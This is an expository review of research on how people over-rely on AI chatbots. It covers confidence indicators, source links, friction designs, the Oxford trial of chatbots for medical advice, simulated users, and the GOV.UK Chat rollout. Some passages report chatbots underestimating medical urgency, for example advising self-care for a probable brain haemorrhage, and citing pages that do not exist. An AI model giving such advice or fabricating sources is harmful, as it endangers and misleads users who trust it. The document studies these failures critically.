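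The level of confidence had a clearer effect than the type of indicator. Participants rated answers with a high-confidence indicator 3.77 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence one 3.62. A high-confidence indicator raised an answer's rating about as much as being correct did. This effect did not detectably depend on whether the answer was correct, so the indicator presumably made wrong answers more believable too. Such indicators can help only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

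After participants learned the correct answers, indicator type no longer affected trust or overall impression. They trusted chatbots that had answered correctly 1.9 standard deviations more than those that had not. The weak effects before the reveal are a bigger problem for indicators than the lack of effect after it, because people who already know the answer don't need an indicator, and chatbot users outside a laboratory are usually not told it.

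Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell further after confident errors, and suggest that cautious indicators may be safer. Some of the extra fall could reflect a higher starting point, since high confidence had already raised trust. They add that confidence indicators seemed to work less well on medical questions, though their test on perceived accuracy found no reliable difference between topics.

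The experiment's main limitation is that participants had nothing to click and no decision to make. It measured what they believed about an answer, but not whether an indicator would have made them check it.

### Uncertainty by the word or by the step

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) recorded how participants checked AI answers. They gave 192 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or use a search panel, and the software logged both. One group saw no uncertainty information. The second saw a single score for the whole answer, the third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw uncertain words shaded red.

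Showing more detail did not make people more careful. Those who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% in the group without uncertainty information, and the increase didn't depend reliably on whether the AI was right. Perhaps the unshaded words looked trustworthy. The reasoning diagram didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but they checked its answers less. They opened links on an estimated 32% of questions with the diagram and 56% without it, and searched the web on 25% with it and 34% without it.

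Some of the searches that the diagram discouraged may have been needless. People with the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while the group without uncertainty information showed no reliable difference. But none of the displays made people more accurate. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups. The questions were hard enough that even participants who searched carefully often got the answer wrong.

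### Links that few people open

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested sources and explanations separately. Their 308 participants answered factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The researchers used a real model to generate the explanations for wrong answers, and they chose genuine, relevant sources.

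| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, which is the effect designers want.

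Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the AI is right. In this experiment, overall accuracy was slightly higher with sources alone (52.6%) than with both (51.5%). If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, accuracy would be 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. Showing both would give higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, although users would still accept more of its errors.

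Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, which could explain some of the difference.

The research method also affected how useful the links appeared. Kim and colleagues first ran a think-aloud study with 16 people using ChatGPT, where the rate of source clicking was 64%. In their later online experiment, it was 26%. The studies differed in several ways, but the researchers note that thinking aloud can itself change behaviour. A team that ran only the think-aloud sessions might have concluded that most users check sources.

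### Conversational tone and a button to verify

An answer's tone can work against these aids. Yazan found that a warm conversational style increased agreement with a chatbot when it was wrong. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar studied the combined effects of tone and verification on 477 people who believed they were helping to test a health assistant. Each participant submitted one question and received false information in a style that was either more or less conversational. One example was the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

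The researchers also varied how the interface helped participants catch errors. Some participants saw only a small icon warning of possible errors. Some had to click a button to verify the answer before they could continue, some could choose to click it, and the rest had no such help. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, written for Penn State University, that the more conversational assistant seemed more credible even when its claims were absurd. The warning icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify. Nearly half of those who had the option did so.

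This suggests that a warning does little unless it leads people to check the answer. But people who chose to click may already have been suspicious, so the required button gives the fairer test. Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results can't show whether the button would also reduce trust in correct answers. Because the researchers measured credibility ratings, the study doesn't show what people would have done with the advice.

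### Making users slow down

*Friction* is a deliberate obstacle, such as a pause, a question or a limit, that makes users think before they accept the AI's output. Chen and Gero (2026) compared six kinds of friction in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*. Each of 24 participants wrote eight short responses to essay questions, one with each kind of friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After each response, they rated their workload and how much the writing felt like their own.

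| Friction | How it worked | Rise in ownership rating (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replied only with questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Users wrote at least 20 words and got back about half as many as they wrote | 1.92 |
| Less is More | The chatbot gave one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | The answer disappeared after 15 seconds until users revealed it again | 1.21 |
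| User Echo | Users drafted their own response before the chatbot replied | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Users held down four keys to see the answer | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot, used as the comparison, scored 2.00. All six frictions also increased workload and time. The task took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. With each friction, the task took longer on average than writing without AI.

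Participants later tried to recall what they had written. The average recall score was 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.40 higher with Elenchus. User Echo was the only friction that didn't reliably improve recall, perhaps because the chatbot still supplied finished text after the user's draft. Some people got around the rules. One met Think Multiplier's word minimum by adding strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies.

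Chen and Gero didn't plant errors or measure reliance, and the essay questions needed no factual research. Their study shows that friction can keep people involved in their writing, but people can remember a false statement well and feel that it is their own. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with wrong answers included to find out whether friction helps people catch mistakes.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether friction reduces errors, using participants' trust ratings to decide when to apply it. When the rating was above 8 out of 10, the program showed the next piece of advice and made the participant wait 10 seconds before deciding. This reduced overreliance and improved accuracy on science questions. When the rating was below 5, the program displayed "AI is thinking…" for 10 seconds before giving its advice, although no extra processing took place. This fake delay didn't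 help, and it would deceive users in a real product.

Showing supporting explanations every time worked less well than showing them only when trust was low, and it lowered doctors' accuracy on the diagnosis task. The researchers suspect that constant exposure to misleading explanations made people trust all explanations less. Participants had to wait 15 seconds whenever a supporting explanation appeared, so the pause may account for part of the benefit.

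In the test with a real language model, 30 people received explanations matched to their trust and another 30 did not. When trust was low or high, accuracy was 58.4% without the matched explanations and 67.8% with them. High-trust participants who had initially disagreed with a wrong answer switched to it 56.4% of the time without the explanations and 42.4% with them. Low-trust participants rejected correct advice 65.1% of the time without them and 44.4% with them. These gains are larger than those from most of the permanent additions, but they depend on trust ratings that few products could collect.

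### When an aid backfires

The main objection to all these aids is that their mere presence can reassure people. Participants in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues said that answers with sources seemed more credible. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. People opened a source in only 28% of these cases, so many must have felt more confident without looking at the sources.

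Sources still reduced overreliance in that experiment, but the sources were real and mostly accurate. Chatbots sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim. Such links could still reassure users while offering nothing useful to anyone who opens them. Explanations carry a similar risk, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer is still persuasive.

The objection is a reason to test each aid rather than to abandon them all. Kim and colleagues recommend testing such features with users before release. The results above would have been hard to predict from the designs alone. Shaded words raised agreement, a reasoning diagram reduced checking, and source links lowered acceptance of errors even though most people never opened them.

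A test can show whether an aid backfires if the test includes right and wrong answers, has a comparison group without the aid, and records the following measures separately for each kind of answer.

| Measure | Sign of a backfire |
|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | It rises when the aid is present |
| Acceptance of right answers | It falls enough to cancel the benefit of catching errors |
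| Links opened and searches made | They fall when the answer is wrong |
| Confidence in the final answer | It rises among people who accepted an error |
| Accuracy after checking | It is no better than without checking |

Satisfaction ratings would be misleading here. In the same experiment, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised the rating of its justification from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7 and also increased agreement with the error.

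Researchers can also plant faults in the aid, such as a high-confidence label on a wrong answer or a link to a real page that contradicts the chatbot's claim. If people accept the claim as readily as they do when the source supports it, the link isn't helping them judge the claim. If they accept it more readily than they would with no link, the team should fix or remove the link.

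## The Oxford trial of chatbots for medical advice

In most of the experiments above, researchers decided what advice the AI would give. In a real conversation, the advice also depends on what the user types, and a patient may not know which symptoms matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether 1,298 UK adults could get useful medical advice from three chatbots. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, registered its design and analysis plan before collecting data and published the trial as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

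### Design and scoring

Participants read a medical scenario and imagined it was happening to them at home. They then said which healthcare service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice. They chose the service from five levels of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, and an ambulance.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot that ran on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

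Three doctors drafted the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised each one until all three agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that each scenario might indicate. The researchers merged these lists and marked a response correct if it named at least one condition on the merged list. Participants therefore did not need the exact diagnosis, and extra wrong guesses did not count against them. Each scenario also included details irrelevant to the illness, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

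Three small pilot studies led the team to reword the instructions and address the scenarios to "you". The one technical problem in the main study was that the chatbots sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers replaced 98 participants and set their target as a number of responses instead of a number of people. They found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

### The gap between models and users

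The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

The groups chose the right level of care about equally often, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. It was also more likely to name the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group scored above 40% on naming conditions, against an average of 35% for chatbot users. The paper's abstract understates this difference by describing the chatbot users' results on both measures as no better than the control group's. People in all four groups tended to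 underestimate how urgent their case was.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap on conditions. A model that listed several possibilities had more chances to be right than participants, who named only 1.33 conditions on average. This doesn't affect the results on level of care, where models and participants each gave a single answer. The gap there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

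The trial also had no group that went without help, so it can't show that a chatbot is worse than no help. It shows that people who could already search the web gained nothing measurable by switching to one of these chatbots. The researchers couldn't count how many people the chatbot misled, because participants didn't give a first answer before consulting it, as they would in a two-step experiment.

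Users' opinions alone would not have revealed the problem. After the trial, Bean and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical use. The GPT-4o group was more willing to do so than the control group, although it had done worse at identifying conditions and no better at choosing what care to seek.

### One headache, two conversations

One scenario describes a 20-year-old engineering student who suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain, and needs emergency care. The doctors' list of relevant conditions also included meningitis and cluster headache.

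Two participants read this text and described the symptoms to GPT-4o. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, gives both conversations. One participant reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers, and seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

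The other participant also mentioned the stiff neck and the light, but wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and asked what to do. GPT-4o replied that it could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage and told the participant to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

Both participants then had to choose a level of care. Anyone who followed the first reply would have picked self-care, the least urgent of the five options, for a condition that can kill. The scenario included the word "suddenly", so the first participant had seen this crucial detail but left it out, presumably without knowing that it mattered. A doctor would probably have asked how the headache started, but GPT-4o didn't. Even without the sudden onset, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs of meningitis, so the omission doesn't fully explain the first reply.

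### Where the right answers were lost

To find out how often this happened, the researchers extracted the medical conditions mentioned in every conversation and compared them with the doctors' lists.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Named one in conversation with a user | Chose the right level of care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
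| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The models named a relevant condition much less often when participants, rather than researchers, described the symptoms. In every group, participants failed to report a relevant condition in at least 47% of the conversations where the chatbot had named one. Command R+ named a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users reported the fewest on average. That difference between users may be due to chance.

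The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could usefully answer.

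The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another focused on a mention of Saudi Arabia that was not central to the case. One advised a British participant to call both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The people who judged hotel reviews with a classifier's help had similar difficulty.

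Some users handled the chatbots well. One user given the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it back to the right answer. Another deliberately held back some symptoms and used them later to check the chatbot's suggestions.

These losses need different fixes. A chatbot can ask about symptoms that users leave out. But more questions won't help much if users can't tell which of several suggestions to take seriously. In that case, designers have to change how the chatbot ranks and presents its conclusions.

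### Exam questions

Developers often cite scores on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, as evidence of a model's medical ability. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model.

The models mostly scored at least 60% on the exam questions, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition, and in 26 it was also higher than the share who chose the right level of care. In several cases a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a team couldn't predict how people would do by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam score.

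This isn't surprising, because in an exam question someone has already picked out the relevant symptoms, put them in medical language and supplied a short list of possible answers. The patient in the trial had to identify the symptoms and put them in medical language, then choose from a list that might not include the right answer.

### Simulated patients

A more realistic automated test replaces the user with a second AI model. The researchers give this *simulated user* a role, some facts and a goal. The simulated user then exchanges messages with the chatbot until it reaches an answer, and the researchers score that answer as they would a person's. In the Oxford version, GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge. The researchers instructed it to use everyday language, keep its messages short and invent no symptoms.

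Teams like simulated users because they can run thousands of conversations overnight, at low cost and without putting anyone at risk. They can also rerun the test with the same simulated patient after every change to the product. Some developers also use simulated users to train assistants.

Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario.

| Who answered the questions | Relevant condition | Right level of care |
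|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The simulation reproduced part of the drop in accuracy on conditions but none of the drop on level of care. The simulated patients' choices also varied less than real people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one.

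A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hardest. To check this, the researchers fitted a line that predicted people's scores from simulated ones. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people did too. For level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so 30 extra points in the simulation corresponded to 6 to 10 among people. For conditions, the slopes were zero or slightly negative.

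With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise. The comparison also used only one prompt and one simulating model, and the team added it after registering the study. On its own, it would be weak evidence against the whole method.

Later studies, however, found similar faults in other settings. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from a standard test of AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also gave more positive feedback than people did.

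Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that simulated the customer changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. The simulations also represented speakers of Indian English and African American English less accurately, so a product that passed tests with simulated customers could still fail those users.

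*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) helps to explain the Oxford result. It compared real users with users simulated by GPT-4.1 on ten awkward habits, including misunderstanding, unclear intent and answering only part of a question. Real users showed all ten. Simulated users repeated themselves too much and almost never showed eight of the ten. Simulated patients who seldom give partial answers will not often reproduce the omissions that misled the chatbots in the trial.

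*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes how researchers are trying to fix this by training simulators on records of real conversations instead of just telling a general model to act like a user. Meanwhile, simulated users can help a team find faults before it recruits anyone, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice even to a cooperative patient. But good results with simulated users don't show how well people will do with the chatbot.

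### Newer models

The models in the trial date from 2024, and OpenAI has since retired the version that participants used. The company told the *New York Times* that its current models answer health questions much better and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

Better medical knowledge could do little to improve the result for identifying conditions, because the old models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. It could do more to improve the result for choosing the level of care, which the models got wrong nearly half the time even when given the full scenario. Models that asked more questions could improve both results.

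Newer products still make mistakes about urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found that it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which people ask follow-up questions and add context instead of relying on a single reply. The objection is fair, and it also supports testing with users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated the urgency. Neither study involved human users, so neither shows whether the gap between model and user has changed.

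### Acting out an illness

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, objected that people may talk to a chatbot differently about an invented illness than about their own. Real patients can check where it hurts and have a strong reason to get the answer right, whereas the Oxford participants earned £2.25 each. But real patients may also be frightened or in pain, and nobody hands them a written summary of their symptoms. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse than the participants did. The control group was acting too, so acting alone wouldn't explain why that group did better.

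Some evidence suggests that real patients also leave things out. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed real conversations about health and found that users sometimes omitted context without meaning to, which could lead to misleading replies.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from people with real symptoms. The Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user, either with standard questions from medical training or with questions the chatbot chose. When participants later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five suggestions.

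The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-led one. Letting the chatbot choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the standard list (72% and 78%, not a reliable difference). The benefit of interviewing fits what doctors have long known about the value of taking a patient's history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

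Breda and colleagues therefore offer good evidence that interviewing gets more of the necessary information out of users. But they scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it or did next. In the Oxford trial, participants discarded many correct suggestions, and an interview may not prevent that.

### Redesigned interfaces

Google has also tested a chatbot with a redesigned screen. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes this "Wayfinding AI", which shows its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. Participants asked their own health questions. The ordinary chatbot asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies, compared with 4.2% for the redesigned one. When people wanted to know what was causing a symptom, conversations averaged 4.96 turns with the redesigned chatbot and 3.29 with the ordinary one. Longer conversations give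 the AI more information, but these figures don't show whether anyone made a better decision.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of what patients intended to do, and what care they actually sought, after using a dedicated symptom checker. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The result may not apply to general chatbots, which are quite different from a tool built for this one task.

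Another Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is reassuring about supervised use, but the study had no comparison group, and patients using a chatbot at home have no physician watching.

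None of these studies measures the Oxford gap again. Doing so would require testing a newer model alone and with members of the public on the same cases, with a control group using ordinary sources. A planned trial, whose registration is copied on Syfrah, comes close to this design. It would compare people using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with people using a search engine and with DeepSeek alone. It would also record each person's first guess without help, as a two-step experiment does.

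### Recommendations and responses

Bean and colleagues conclude that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care. They recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators make testing with human users a foundation for evaluating such systems before any release. They suggest starting with written scenarios, which put nobody at risk, and moving to more realistic conditions once a chatbot does well. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, senior author Adam Mahdi compares such testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

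The comparison with medicines is difficult in practice because a chatbot, unlike a drug, may change several times before the results of its trial appear. The Oxford team finished collecting data in October 2024 and published 16 months later. However, a company could run a smaller version of the trial much faster and reuse the scenarios and scoring for each new model.

OpenAI responded publicly by citing internal data on newer models' errors and follow-up questions. The data measure how the models behave, not what users decide afterwards. Meta did not respond to the *New York Times*.

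Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, asks in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* whether the NHS should help people use commercial chatbots more safely, while accepting that it has no obvious mandate to do so. Advice to patients such as "say when it started and how quickly" might have helped the participant with the headache. But Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told the *New York Times* that users shouldn't necessarily have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask for the information they need, as doctors do.

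On 6 January 2026, shortly before the trial appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration loosened its guidance on some AI-enabled health software. According to Digital Health Insights, the update did not directly cover consumer chatbots. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January.

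## GOV.UK Chat

The UK government introduced its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in stages, much as the Oxford team recommended for medical chatbots. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built a first prototype in July 2023 and launched the chatbot publicly in May 2026. In between, it tested successive versions with users to decide what to change and who should get access next.

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas. It uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means it searches GOV.UK guidance for relevant passages and gives them to a language model to write an answer from. Automatic filters check the answer before the user sees it alongside links to its source pages. Retrieval makes invented answers less likely, but the search can miss the right passage, and the model can leave out a condition that changes what a rule means.

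| Stage | Who could use it | Language model | What the team did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2023 | Government staff, then a dozen users, then 1,000 invited people | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Held back release; worked on accuracy and warnings |
| Web pilot, from November 2024 | 10,136 people, through GOV.UK's business pages | OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Added clarifying questions; moved to Anthropic's models |
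| App pilot, 2025 | 641 people with Apple devices | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Opened it to everyone with the GOV.UK app |
| Soft launch, 26 March 2026 | All app users, without publicity | Claude | Watched its performance for seven weeks |
| Public launch, 14 May 2026 | All app users | Claude | Planned tests on the website |

### The 2023 prototype

Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five test phases of a couple of weeks each. Only government staff took part in the first three, and some of them tried their hardest to make the system misbehave. A dozen users then tried it, with good results, so the team invited 1,000 people.

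In a follow-up survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. But experts who assessed a sample of the answers found them not accurate enough for a government site. A few answers contained made-up information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The team also had nothing to compare the ratings with. When readers asked whether people were more satisfied with the chatbot than with the site's ordinary search, a team member replied that the existing search metrics weren't suitable for a comparison.

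The team held back a wider release and worked on the faults. For example, the system had failed to answer some questions because the relevant page was too long to process, so later versions split pages into sections. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging such changes: whether answers stick to the guidance, address the question, get the facts right, include all necessary details, stay consistent and avoid embarrassing the government. Each change had to improve at least one criterion without worsening any other. The team also ruled out patches for individual questions, because a fix had to work across the whole site.

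### Why users dismissed the risk

The prototype also showed that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK, a problem that better answers would not solve. Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes three mistaken beliefs among users. Some thought answers could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought an answer would be wrong only if they had made a mistake in the question, and some thought they would spot any error.

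These beliefs have some basis. GOV.UK guidance is generally reliable, badly phrased questions did cause many of the prototype's fabrications, and someone who knows a subject well may notice a mistake. But people mostly ask the government questions because they don't know the answer. A new landlord who asks which costs are deductible has no way to notice that one is missing from the list.

In tests, the GOV.UK crown logo suggested to users that the chatbot was trustworthy, so the team tried to weaken the association with the brand by making the chatbot look different from the rest of the site. It had an avatar, an emoji in the welcome message and the label "experimental". The team also tested deliberately provocative designs to find out which elements users noticed. A friendlier look carries a risk, since Yazan found that a warm conversational style made people agree more often with a chatbot's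 wrong answers. The published findings report that users found yellow friendly, but not whether it affected how carefully they read.

### Three versions of a warning

Early versions of the chatbot had a short warning on the start page. The team then moved it to a separate "before you start" page. Neither placement was effective enough in testing, so the designers put the warning into the chat itself. When someone first opened the chatbot, messages appeared one after another, with enough time to read each before the next. The user then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

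The messages explained that the model could produce false information and present it confidently. They described this as a limitation of all generative AI, because the team didn't want users to think it was specific to GOV.UK Chat.

After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot's answers could be inaccurate. The Government Digital Service says this is a lot higher than in earlier tests, but that it had asked earlier participants in a slightly different way. It is therefore hard to know how much the new warning helped. Suppose the earlier question was "How accurate do you expect the answers to be?" and the later one was "Can the answers contain mistakes?" Someone who would have answered "very accurate" to the first could easily answer "yes" to the second without having read any warning. The team did not publish either wording, the earlier percentage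 or the number of participants. A better test would have asked two randomly chosen groups the same question, after showing one the old warning and the other the new one.

Even if the figure is accurate, about one in five participants who had been through the new warning still didn't understand that the answers could be wrong. The rest may not have been much safer, because a person can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still expect to notice them, which was one of the three beliefs the team set out to correct. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a warning icon alone made no difference.

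A reader from Wirral Council raised a more basic objection in a comment on the team's post. He wrote that most of the effort seemed to go into explaining why the product wasn't good enough, and that it would be better to wait until the technology stopped inventing things. Kuba Bartwicki, the lead designer, replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that testing in the open would help the team find the remaining faults. Waiting for perfect accuracy would probably mean never launching, and people would go on asking commercial chatbots the same questions. But the objection does show that the warning has to change what users do with a wrong answer, because otherwise it mostly protects the service.

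The team later cut the messages to three for the app, covering what the chatbot is for, the need to double-check answers, and how the service uses conversation data. Shorter messages are more likely to be read, but the team has not reported whether the share of users who understand the risk stayed near 80%.

### "Check this answer"

GOV.UK Chat shows links under each answer to the pages that the model used, with a prompt to check them. The developers first used the links to see which pages the system had found. In early tests, users wanted them too, and followed them to read more or to reassure themselves. The team concluded that the sources were a marker of credibility.

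This is a mixed result for an interface meant to encourage checking, because links can also reassure people who never open them. GOV.UK Chat's links are better than most because they lead to official guidance and the system takes steps to avoid inventing addresses. But they help only users who follow them and read far enough to find the condition the answer left out.

The government relies on users to check GOV.UK Chat's answers, which no official reads first. Departments have to publish a standard record of the algorithmic tools they use, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the record for this tool, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025. Under "human review", it lists the user, who can see the source pages and is encouraged to check them.

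### The web and app pilots

By November 2024 the chatbot had the new warning, the links for checking answers, and filters to block unsuitable questions and answers. Tax officials were scoring its answers, and content designers had written model answers for comparison. Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced a pilot for people who used GOV.UK to run a business. They joined a waiting list through a link on selected business pages. During the pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions.

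For the app pilot in 2025, the team had permission to admit up to 2,000 people for four weeks, and 641 took part, asking 2,670 questions. The researchers focused on what had changed since the web pilot. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) lists the methods used in both pilots. The last column of the table below describes what each method could reveal about overreliance.

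| Pilot | Method | Size | Could it show whether users caught errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | Remote usability tests | 99 people, five timed tasks each | Yes, if the tasks had known answers |
| Web | Diary study | 15 people for a week, plus 30 hours of interviews and observation | Only the errors they noticed |
| Web | Survey | 576 responses, with the 2,135 questions those people had asked | Only by matching opinions to answer quality |
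| Web | Manual scoring | 419 conversations; 1,084 question-answer pairs | No, it finds the errors but not the users' response |
| Web | Analysis of user journeys | 4,764 journeys | Partly, through clicks on source links |
| Web | Close reading of conversations | 29 conversations | Partly, where users challenged an answer |
| App | Usage analysis | 641 people | Partly, through clicks on source links |
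| App | Answer quality review | 1,338 in-scope questions | No |
| App | Speed study | 144 people, four speeds and three ways of displaying answers | No |
| App | Observed sessions | 12 people from three user groups | Yes, but in small numbers |
| App | Survey | 45 responses | No |

In the web pilot, some people got no answer because they phrased their questions in a way that the chatbot couldn't answer with confidence. In response, the team made it ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous. By the end of the pilots, it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Other people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal records. The chatbot can't offer that, so the team is working on a way to hand users over to departments' support staff.

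Showing answers sooner conflicted with checking them for safety. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, and people in the speed study were more satisfied when the researchers simulated faster ones. The team could show the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, which users liked. However, the filters currently check the complete answer before anyone sees it, so the team would have to redesign them first. It has not yet done so, and says that accuracy matters most.

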